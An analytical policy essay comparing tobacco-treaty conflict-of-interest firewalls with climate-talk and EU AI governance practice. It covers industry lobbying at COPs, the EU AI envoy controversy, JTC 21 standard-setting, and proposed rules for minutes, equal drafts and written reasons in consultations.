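### How the tobacco conferences apply it

At the tobacco treaty's own COPs, governments are largely responsible for policing their own delegations. In 2018 they agreed that each government, when naming its delegates, would declare that it had observed Article 5.3 and considered the advice against bringing industry staff. Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021) explains that a government may use a declaration-of-interest form or any other format that suits its procedures.

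Some governments had wanted to make the declarations compulsory. The tobacco researcher Stella Bialous told Devex (*At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics*) that the conference usually decides by consensus and that a voluntary rule is easier to agree on. Voluntary filing was still a problem at the tenth conference, in 2024, where the regional groups for Africa, the Americas and South-East Asia were urging other countries to file the forms, according to Corporate Accountability's *Safeguarding public health from Big Tobacco* (2025).

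A declaration also depends on the honesty of the government that makes it. Corporate Accountability's *Maximizing transparency and strengthening industry accountability through the global tobacco treaty* repeats an allegation that Philip Morris International recruited Philippine delegates to advance its agenda at the 2024 conference. Albanian Daily News' *Tobacco Industry Targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP Negotiations* reports that the treaty's secretariat warned of "outright attempts to manipulate delegations" before the 2025 conference.

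Keeping the industry out has made the conferences less open. Before the 2016 conference in India, Rossel complained in *Let in the light*, an article for a tobacco trade magazine, that the previous two had excluded the public and the media. The complaint is fair, though the industry has an obvious interest in making it. Corporate Accountability says that members of the public and the media must file a declaration of interest to attend. A lobbyist could file a false one, so closing the gallery keeps lobbyists out more reliably, but it also shuts out reporters.

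### Compliance and effect

By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure in line with the Article 5.3 guidelines, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization - Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3*, a study of 17 Indian states. One measure is a low standard, because the guidelines contain 34 detailed recommendations (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022, *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*). An official assessment made after the treaty's first decade, cited in the Indian study, found Article 5.3 to be one of the treaty's least implemented provisions.

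In the Global Tobacco Index (2025), in which civil society groups score how well governments resist the tobacco industry, scores worsened in 46 of 90 countries and improved in 34. The index reports that companies especially targeted ministries other than health, partly because officials there know less about the rule. *'That is a Ministry of Health thing'* describes the same problem in Uganda.

The European Commission has had similar trouble with its trade officials. The Examination's *Top EU watchdog to investigate tobacco industry’s undisclosed meetings with EU staff* (2026) reports at least six undisclosed meetings between Commission staff and Philip Morris International from September 2022 through 2024. The company wanted help opposing taxes and restrictions in ten countries. Commission staff raised its complaints with Turkey and issued a trade-barrier notice after Mexico banned heated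 tobacco. Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry in August 2026. The Commission says it "strictly follows" the treaty and avoids such meetings unless strictly necessary.

Some evidence suggests that interference matters for health. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compared 30 countries' scores on the 2019 edition of the index with WHO data from 2021. Countries with more interference had weaker tobacco controls (p = 0.035) and more adults who smoked daily (p = 0.036). The results are modest and the sample is small, and a government that cares little about smoking would probably welcome the industry and pass weak laws anyway. The study also did not measure the effect of adopting a firewall.

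Suba argues for a similar rule at the COPs and writes that WHO's experience shows "strong safeguards can work", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Governments can agree on a firewall against a powerful industry, and those that apply it seriously may well benefit. But many don't apply it seriously, and nobody seems to have isolated its effect on policy.

### Why the climate talks have no such rule

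The UNFCCC has no formal conflict-of-interest policy on fossil-fuel participation. The Kick Big Polluters Out coalition has for years called for an "Accountability Framework" that would include one. Several official observer groups, including those for trade unions, women and young people, also want to end polluters' power to write the rules. Suba also demands steps that a COP presidency could take alone, such as refusing sponsors and consultancies with ties to heavy polluters.

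Campaigners differ on how strict a firewall should be. A conflict-of-interest policy could assess people case by case and admit some of them to some meetings. Corporate Accountability's *It’s past time the UN kicked Big Polluters out* (2025) goes further and argues that no fossil-fuel lobbyists should be at treaty talks.

When governments reviewed the rules for observers at the Bonn talks in 2016 and 2017, Ecuador and other developing countries wanted a conflict-of-interest policy. The United States, the EU and Australia resisted, objecting that there was no agreed definition of a conflict of interest, that the process should stay open, and that energy companies would supply much of the technology and money for cutting emissions. Since the COPs work by consensus, their opposition was enough to stop the proposal.

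The complaint about definitions has some merit. KBPO has had the same difficulty classifying chambers of commerce and utilities that own wind farms. But a rule could start with staff of companies that mainly produce oil, gas or coal, and leave the mixed cases for later. The tobacco guidelines are no more precise, since they refer to anyone employed by the industry or by "any entity working to further its interests".

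The argument for admitting companies because they will supply the solutions is weaker. Building a wind farm is different work from negotiating a text, and a government can buy technology from a company without bringing that company to the talks.

State-owned companies are a much harder problem. The tobacco guidelines treat them like any other tobacco company and tell governments to keep the companies' employees off their delegations. An equivalent climate rule would apply to Saudi Aramco, Norway's Equinor and the Emirati company ADNOC. It would have disqualified ADNOC's chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, from presiding over COP28, the first COP to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. Most national oil companies attend in government delegations, many of them from developing countries, so the rule would fall heavily on states whose consent it needs.

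Even if Saudi Arabia agreed, the firewall might change little, because the kingdom could exclude Aramco employees from its delegation and send energy ministry officials who would defend nearly the same interests. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments are meant to address this problem by separating the people who make tobacco policy from those who manage the state's tobacco business. That separation is feasible when cigarettes are a minor source of revenue, but it is hard to imagine in a state that depends on oil revenue, where the finance ministry has as much at stake as the company.

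### What governments have done on their own

A government can exclude oil companies from its own delegation without waiting for a UN rule. The European Commission gave places to five fossil-fuel representatives at COP28 and to none at the three conferences since. But according to Sabido, it refuses to say officially that it will keep excluding them.

EU member states have varied much more. Sabido reports that only 15 of the 27 brought any fossil-fuel lobbyists between COP28 and COP30. The combined total for member states and the Commission fell from 132 lobbyists in Dubai to 116 in Baku and 84 in Belém.

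At COP31, France brought 17 fossil-fuel lobbyists, down from 22, and Italy brought 50, up from 12. Italy's group included the oil company Eni's chief international lobbyist and seven people from the gas utility Edison. Belgium brought five, all from the offshore engineering company Jan de Nul. The lobbyists in all three groups had overflow badges.

Sabido's headline is that the EU brought fewer lobbyists than before, but the article gives no total for Antalya. France and Italy together brought 67, up from 34. For the EU total to have fallen from 84, the other 25 member states must have brought fewer than 17 combined, and Belgium alone brought five. That is possible, but the article's figures do not establish it.

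Campaigners had written to all three governments and the Commission before the conference. The letters may have helped in Paris and Brussels, but they failed in Rome. Voluntary exclusion works where a government already wants it, and the next minister can reverse it. It is also harder for some governments than others. The Commission owns no oil company, while the Italian state is Eni's largest shareholder. A company that one government leaves out of its delegation can also ask another for a badge or attend with a trade association.

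A public promise from the Commission would make a reversal more embarrassing, though it would not solve these problems. The Commission's refusal to make one suggests it wants to remain able to reverse its position.

### Whether the tobacco test fits oil and AI

The tobacco firewall is based on the claim that the industry's interests cannot be reconciled with the public's. Whether it should extend to oil companies or AI developers depends on how far the same is true of them.

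| | Tobacco company | Oil company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ordinary use of the product cause the harm? | Yes | Yes, through emissions | Sometimes; it depends on the model and the use |
| Does policy aim to shrink the market? | Yes | Yes, over decades | Generally no; it aims to make products safer |
| Could the company prosper if the policy succeeded? | Only by selling something else | Perhaps, by changing its business | Yes |
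| Do regulators need its help? | Very little | Some, on energy systems | A great deal, on its own models |

The tobacco analogy holds fairly well for an oil company that intends to keep expanding production. Its sales cause the harm that the treaty exists to limit, and a successful treaty would leave some of its reserves in the ground. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because the world still runs on oil and gas. Unlike an end to cigarettes, a sudden end to fossil fuels would be a disaster, so governments have to plan the decline with the companies that supply the fuel in the meantime. That is a good reason to talk to them about pipelines and power stations, but a weak reason to include them in a delegation that is negotiating how fast the decline should be.

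The general analogy fails for AI developers, because most AI policy assumes that people will go on using the technology and tries to make it safer, and a developer can profit from safe products. Applying the tobacco guidelines literally would also remove much of the AI governance that now exists. Governments could not have accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, because the guidelines reject voluntary arrangements with the industry. Governments without the legal power to demand access to unreleased models could hardly test them, because they could not make agreements with developers.

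A developer can have an irreconcilable interest in a particular decision, such as whether its own model is safe enough to release or whether it should pay for the damage the model causes, even if it has none in AI policy as a whole. If governments decided to halt the development of the most powerful models, a company whose business is building them would be in roughly the same position as an oil company at a COP.

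A firewall in AI governance should therefore apply to particular decisions rather than to the whole industry. It would exclude a company from the stages where it has a direct stake in the outcome and let it take part in the others.

### Evidence without drafting

The simplest firewall would let companies submit evidence, answer questions and criticise drafts, but leave the writing to others. The EU code of practice formally worked this way, with independent experts writing it and companies commenting. But the separation was incomplete, because providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and the Commission hired consultants with commercial ties to companies the code would cover.

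JTC 21 has no such firewall, and a complete one would be drastic. Company employees write much of the text there, and by one insider's account only a handful of people in a national committee do any writing. If the standards bodies excluded corporate experts, they would need to pay others to do the work, and the standards are already late.

A smaller step would be to bar providers' employees from editing a standard or leading the group that drafts it, while letting them propose and oppose wording like everyone else. The editor has the most control over the text, so this would address the greatest risk with moderate drawbacks. Companies would still have more power over the standard than they had over the code. The rule would also miss consultants unless they had to name their clients.

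### Screening advisers: the case of the AI envoy

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the post is unpaid, runs until 31 March 2027 and involves writing a report with recommendations. The Commission said special advisers bring expertise "where and when it is needed".

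The European Commission's rules require each commissioner to ensure that a special adviser's duties do not conflict with any outside activities. Four campaign groups cited this requirement in an open letter, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), and argued that nothing could mitigate the AI envoy's conflict of interest. Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also objected to the appointment (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*).

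The Commission answered that it had assessed the risk beforehand and that Snabe would suspend two roles, on Google Cloud's advisory board and on the board of the software company C3.ai. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) adds that the Commission promised further safeguards for when Snabe leaves the post and might return to industry.

Suspending those roles was sensible, but it left in place the most relevant one, at Siemens, which sells AI for factories, a business close to the subject of the report. *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) noted that the appointment came weeks after the company helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules. The campaigners also listed Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power generation for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with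 holdings across the digital industry. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reported that one campaigner, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, said Snabe owned AI shares worth millions of euros.

The groups received no reply over the summer, and Anjinho opened an inquiry on 10 September. The inquiry was narrow at first, asking the Commission to put right its failure to answer the letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). On 12 November she published a case about the appointment itself, European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), which her office files under conflicts of interest and lack of transparency.

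Meanwhile, Snabe was already giving advice. *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that he urged commissioners to use AI to raise productivity instead of chasing American and Chinese models. This may well be good advice, and plenty of people with no stake would agree, but it is also what one would expect from the chairman of a company that sells industrial AI. Outsiders cannot tell how much the merits of the advice and the company's interests each influenced him. This uncertainty is the main harm a conflict of interest does, even when the adviser is honest.

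A firewall that let people with company roles give evidence but not draft recommendations would have handled the case more easily. The Commission could have invited Snabe to testify about industrial AI at any length, and asked someone without a company role to write the recommendations. It would have lost some of Snabe's contacts and authority but very little of the expertise.

### Waiting before changing sides

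Conflict-of-interest rules include screening for people who arrive from industry and waiting periods for officials who leave for it. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company may treat it leniently, and one who has just taken such a job knows which former colleagues to lobby. The EU's Staff Regulations require officials to report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and in principle bar senior officials from lobbying their former colleagues for 12 months.

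A one-year lobbying ban can expire before negotiators finish an AI law. Cédric O, the former French minister who later co-founded Mistral, left the government in May 2022, and negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. A 12-month ban would have expired before the final months of the talks, while a two-year ban would have lasted until after the agreement.

Long cooling-off periods make recruitment harder for public bodies, which already struggle to hire people who understand advanced models. Few will join if they cannot return to their field. A ban on lobbying former colleagues is therefore better than a ban on working in the industry. An engineer who leaves the AI Office could go back to building models the next day, as long as someone else at the company handles its contact with the office.

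### Conflict rules on scientific panels

The bodies that assess evidence for governments have taken a milder approach. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. It defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict unless the person stands to gain from it. Authors declare their interests, and the panel can ask them to resolve a conflict or step aside.

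The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy does not exclude anyone merely for working in a particular industry. Employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco have worked on IPCC reports, which annoyed campaigners. They were a small minority of the authors, and thousands of outside reviewers could check the text, which makes it harder for one person to slant a chapter.

The General Assembly resolution that created the Global Dialogue also created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees may not serve on the panel, but there is no such ban on employees of AI companies.

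Disclosure matters more on this panel than on the IPCC because AI research has closer ties to industry. A complete ban would exclude many of the people who know the most advanced models best, but the limit on affiliations is useful, and other forums could borrow it. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei in JTC 21. A limit of two per company would have halved those contingents without excluding anyone's point of view. Companies could evade the limit by hiring consultants, so it would also need a rule requiring consultants to name their clients.

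### Lost expertise and hidden lobbying

Opponents of firewalls argue that officials who shut companies out will write worse rules. This is a serious objection in AI, where the developer may be the only one who knows how a model behaves in testing. It applies more to the tobacco model than to narrower firewalls, which let companies submit all the evidence they have. Under a narrower firewall, drafters can't have a company's engineer supply finished wording, which is a real loss when the subject is highly technical and time is short.

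Opponents of excluding industry also argue that it leads companies to lobby in secret. The tobacco industry's conduct gives this some support. Tobacco companies that could not openly join a delegation allegedly recruited existing delegates, and Philip Morris International took its complaints to trade officials, who did not disclose the meetings.

But the firewall is not to blame for all of this. The tobacco guidelines limit contact with the industry and require that any necessary contact be made public, and the Commission's trade officials appear to have neglected the second requirement. Tobacco companies had also lobbied in secret for decades before the treaty existed. Admitting an industry does not make its lobbying public either, since the COP participant list does not record who met whom.

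A firewall that covered only the AI Office would leave companies free to lobby national ministries instead, as Google did in Germany during the drafting of the code of practice. This is a better reason to extend the firewall to ministries than to abandon it. Ministry officials would then at least have to record whom they met and what the company wanted.

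## Structured consultation

When a firewall keeps companies out of the drafting, they and their critics still need a way to submit evidence and criticise drafts. The UN climate talks have had a system for this since the 1990s, which groups observer organisations by the interest they represent and gives each group much the same rights.

### Constituencies at the climate talks

The UNFCCC calls these groups constituencies. The first two were for business and environmental organisations. UNFCCC's *Non-governmental organization constituencies* (2022) dates the addition of local governments to 1995, Indigenous peoples to 2001, research institutes to 2003, trade unions to 2008, and women's and youth groups to 2011. UNFCCC's *Statistics on Admission* lists a ninth, for farmers. Joining is voluntary. Each constituency has a focal point, who passes on information from the secretariat, proposes speakers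 and helps fill the places at restricted meetings.

A constituency can make statements in plenary. It also gets one seat in the negotiating meetings that observers may attend, where its representative can speak at the end if governments agree and there is time. A member has to file written submissions on the constituency's behalf, because the online portal accepts them only from governments and admitted organisations. Constituencies also meet the COP presidency. Azerbaijan and Brazil held monthly meetings with them before COP29 and COP30, and each conference included an open dialogue between observers and governments. A 2022 background note by the UNFCCC quotes the governments' understanding that the results of such dialogues "should have persuasive value only".

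Giving each of the nine constituencies one seat limits the advantage of numbers. Business has one seat however many people trade associations send. An undated UNFCCC chart shows that environmental groups make up 42.1% of admitted non-governmental organisations, business groups 12.4% and trade unions 0.5%, but each of these constituencies has one seat.

The system seems to work best on technical subjects. In 2024 and 2025, every constituency could attend and speak at all the negotiating sessions on Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, which sets up a UN carbon market. The market's supervisory body also issued 30 calls for written input and received 495 submissions. Carbon traders have a large interest in those rules, and their critics had the same formal opportunities to take part.

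The UNFCCC concedes that opportunities for substantive engagement have not kept pace with the number of observers. There were 4,081 admitted observer organisations at the end of 2025, and about 1,250 applications were pending in March 2026. Observers made 136 plenary statements in 2024 and 2025, or one for every 30 admitted organisations.

Companies can avoid this system by attending on government badges. Observer organisations must be non-profit, so an oil company can use the business constituency only through a trade association, and it shares one seat with every other industry. An executive with a government badge needs neither the association nor the seat, and can talk to that government's negotiators without submitting anything in writing. COP30 had 16,506 people on government badges, including overflow badges, and 11,072 observers. Most of the people on government badges probably did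 not work for companies, but most of the fossil-fuel lobbyists counted at COP29 had such badges.

Governments have so far treated overflow badges mainly as a cause of crowding. Draft conclusions from the June 2026 talks in Bonn, published by the UNFCCC, reminded them to consider how the badges affect accommodation prices, conference services and observer participation. The conclusions also invited proposals by 31 March 2027 for managing the growing number of observers. Any reform that covers only observers will still let industry representatives attend on government badges. The Bonn session did include an open dialogue on integrity and conflicts of interest, which Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026) calls the first in the climate regime's thirty years.

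### Expert-group rules for standards

The European Commission consults expert groups when it prepares laws. A 2016 Commission decision requires officials to seek a balance of interests in these groups as far as possible, name the members in a public register, and publish agendas and minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory wants similar rules for JTC 21.

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission objected that AI providers could not declare themselves free of conflicts of interest, as expert-group members must. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the 2016 decision requires such declarations from people appointed in a personal capacity, who are supposed to act independently. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups can also belong to expert groups as organisations, and nobody expects them to be disinterested. JTC 21 could follow that model and keep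 its corporate engineers.

Balancing membership would be harder than publishing agendas, minutes and affiliations. The Commission chooses the members of its expert groups, but national standards bodies appoint the experts in JTC 21, and none of them controls the overall mix. A national body could have good reasons to send an industry expert and still make the committee less balanced. Publication doesn't require these bodies to coordinate their appointments.

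It is less clear whether the Commission could order publication, a question the European Ombudsman raised in April 2026. A new law could settle this, and the Commission has proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Lawmakers could add a duty to publish minutes and affiliations for any standard that gives companies a presumption of conformity. The case for openness is arguably stronger here than for expert groups, which only advise.

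### Grants for groups outside big industry

Publishing minutes does little to help a consumer group that can't afford to send anyone to the meeting. The EU therefore pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting. The European Commission reported their average yearly grants in the same reply.

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant | Part in JTC 21 |
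|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and is active in several working groups |

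The grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they cover all European standards, not only those on AI. The reply doesn't include a figure for JTC 21. The largest grant goes to a business group, Small Business Standards. Small firms often disagree with large technology companies, but they may well agree with them about the cost of compliance. Without that grant, the total is just under €2.6 million.

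The Commission says that the grants cover most of the four organisations' costs and that the funding grew between 2015 and 2023. The funding has clearly supported more than a token presence, since three of the four hold leading positions in JTC 21. The Commission has also funded separate projects to help civil society and small firms take part.

The Commission also lists remaining obstacles. Standards take years to write, which makes taking part expensive. The governance of the European and national standards bodies is another obstacle, as is a shortage of people who understand standardisation. The four organisations still struggle to contribute to international standards, and they think patchy participation at national level weakens them in Europe.

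More money would help with staff and training, but ANEC can have an expert in every working group and still lose if no consumer organisation sits on the national committees that decide how to vote. Some of any extra funding would therefore be better spent on national consumer groups and unions than on the Brussels organisations.

### What written comments bring in

A written consultation is easier to join than a committee. In the United States, a federal agency that proposes a rule must normally invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran and colleagues studied what evidence these comments contain when the subject is AI.

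The researchers searched the government's official register for proposals and requests for information that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response. They found 40, from ten agencies, which had drawn nearly 13,700 comments. Removing comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and tested its accuracy on comments they had marked up by hand. They then sorted the commenters into six types and compared how much each type cited in comments of equal length.

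In a comment of average length, businesses cited about four sources, individuals two or three, trade associations six to seven, and civil society groups, universities and government bodies eight to ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses did, and the researchers suggest that companies leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

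The researchers also looked at how often commenters cited their own work. More than half of these self-citations came from 38 commenters, about 5% of the total. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so an official who wants to guard against self-serving evidence should watch particular organisations rather than one sector. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. No type of commenter differed reliably from businesses in how often they cited preprints.

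These results are good evidence that an open written procedure brings in material that companies would not supply. An agency that met only AI developers would have missed most of the academic research. The results are weaker evidence that developers have no information advantage, because the study counts citations. It would not count a company's description of how its own model behaved in an unpublished test, even though that description may include information nobody else has.

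The study also can't show whether officials used any of the evidence. Many of the proposals have not led to a regulation, so there was no outcome to measure. Other research cited in the paper finds at best a weak link between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain.

### The provider workshops under four rules

On its March 2025 web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promised transparency about the separate workshops that model providers had with the code's chairs, but other participants reportedly never saw the minutes. The workshops might have been fairer if the rules had required published minutes, the same draft for everyone at the same time, equal meeting time, and written reasons for each change.

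Published minutes would have shown what companies asked for in person. Before the companies' joint paper of February 2025, the chairs had already suggested removing large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks. Minutes of the earlier workshops could have shown whether a company had raised the idea first. They would also have let others reply to the companies. Comments on the second draft from the copyright group were due on 15 January, but the provider workshops were scheduled for the week of 20 January, so the companies could answer everyone else's objections after the deadline for making them. A general plenary followed on 27 January, but it was only meant to sum up.

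Minutes would probably do little to stop companies speaking freely, which is the usual objection to them, because competitors sat in the same workshops and presumably kept their most valuable secrets to themselves anyway. A company with something confidential to explain could ask for a separate session, and the minutes could record its name and the subject. The AI Office's own staff should write the minutes, because Kroet reported a complaint about the outside consultants' ties to industry.

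A rule that everyone must receive the same draft would have prevented the exclusive access that Nemitz and Oueslati alleged shortly before publication. The rule would have added no work if the allegation is wrong. If it is right, the AI Office could have complied by posting the text online on the day it went to the companies. Other participants would also have needed time to respond, which would have meant a fourth draft and another round of comments.

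Equal meeting time is harder to define. If about 30 companies attended a two-hour provider workshop, each would get about four minutes. Giving the other 370 or so organisations the same time would take almost 25 hours in every round. Giving each type of participant its own workshop would be more practical. Besides model providers, the Commission mentions on its page companies that build on the models, industry organisations, civil society, rightsholders, and academics and independent experts. Five more two-hour workshops would add ten hours to each round.

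But three of those six groups are businesses, so industry would get half the time even without counting rightsholders, many of which are also companies. At a COP, business has one of nine constituencies. Whoever draws up the groups largely decides the balance, and the AI Office would have to defend its choice in public. Even a rough division would have given civil society a workshop after the first draft, when large changes were still possible, instead of after the third.

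Written reasons would probably have revealed the most. The final code has no measure on third-party data, and the public doesn't know whether the chairs thought such a measure was unworkable, thought it went beyond the AI Act, or gave it up to win signatures. Each reason would call for a different response from rightsholders. To save time, the chairs could have explained only the changes that added, removed or weakened a commitment. If a draft had fifty such changes and each took an hour to explain, the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs would have spent about four hours each.

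Drafters will not always give their real reasons. US agencies, for example, often discuss comments to build a record that will stand up in court. But minutes make an incomplete explanation easier to spot. If the chairs wrote that a measure was technically impossible and the minutes showed that companies had complained only about its cost, critics could point to the discrepancy.

The Commission could have followed all four rules in the time it took. The table compares the last part of the process with a possible alternative.

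| Step in 2025 | What happened or was scheduled | With the four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Third draft | 11 March | 11 March |
| Workshops | Week of 24 March, for providers | Same week, for all six groups |
| Minutes published | Not shared, according to participants | 4 April |
| Comments on the third draft close | 30 March | 11 April |
| Fourth draft, with reasons | None | 6 June |
| Comments on the fourth draft close | None | 20 June |
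| Final code, with reasons | 10 July | 10 July |

The alternative would have given the chairs eight weeks to write a fourth draft, about as long as they took to write the third after comments closed, and then 20 days for the final text. Those 20 days would have been tight, and the chairs might have needed some of them for talks with the member states. The alternative would also have missed the legal deadline of 2 May, as the real process did. The main drawback would have been more work for the chairs and the AI Office, including another round of comments to read, rather than a delay to the code.

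The rules would need to cover all contact between participants and the chairs. Otherwise a company could say little in the workshop and make its real case in a private call the next day.

### Unequal staff and too many voices

Equal rights are less useful to a group that has nobody to send. Research cited by the UNFCCC found that about 65% of observer organisations attend only one session of the climate talks. Newcomers have the same badge as organisations that return every year, but don't know the officials and procedures as those organisations do. The secretariat has had no money for extra training. Corporate Europe Observatory describes independent experts and civil society in AI standard-setting as "out-numbered, under-funded".

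Small organisations seem to do better in written consultations. In the American comments, civil society groups cited more than twice as much evidence as businesses, though the study left out short comments and so missed many of the people with the least time. This suggests that longer comment periods may help small organisations more than extra meetings would. The comment period on the second draft of the code ran over Christmas, which was hardest on groups with one policy officer.

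Consulting everyone also produces more material than drafters can read. The code had nearly 1,000 participants. The climate talks handle this by asking observers to speak through their constituencies, but that leaves people out as well. Two networks coordinate the environmental constituency, and the UNFCCC's 2022 background note shows that 82% of the environmental organisations at COP26 belonged to neither. The secretariat hands out tickets for restricted meetings itself when it has the staff, and otherwise relies on the two networks to do it.

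Joint submissions are a reasonable compromise for the code of practice. Organisations that agree could submit one text, and the chairs would have to answer its main points. Anyone who disagreed could still write separately but would be less sure of a detailed reply. Companies already work this way, as their joint paper on the second draft shows.

### Consultation without power

A government can consult widely and still ignore what it hears. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" at the AI summits, where organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but leave it out of setting the agenda and making decisions. Hickok and colleagues also criticise the lack of any standard process for collecting contributions and using them in the results. A host can then cite the number of participants as proof that a summit was inclusive, regardless of how much they influenced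 it.

Some campaigners decide to withdraw, as Reporters Without Borders did when it left the drafting of the code. A group that leaves denies the organisers a claim to broad support but gives up whatever influence it had. Groups now mostly have to guess whether drafters seriously considered the proposals they rejected. Written reasons would help groups judge this and decide whether to stay, and a group that left could quote those reasons.

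Companies can take part in the whole process and then reject the result, as Meta did when it attended the provider workshops but did not sign the code. None of the four rules would have changed that. Minutes might have discouraged companies from threatening not to sign unless a measure was deleted, since the threat would have been on record. But Meta and Google made their doubts about signing public anyway, so the deterrent would probably have been small.

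A company's refusal to cooperate is less of a threat when officials have another way to reach the same goal. For high-risk AI systems, the alternative would be common specifications written by the Commission. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for any at that stage. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and it might issue guidance to cover the delay. Companies that expect the Commission to wait have less reason to compromise in JTC 21. Similarly, if the Commission had prepared its own rules before the first workshop on the code of practice, companies could still have refused to sign the code, but they would have gained less by threatening to.
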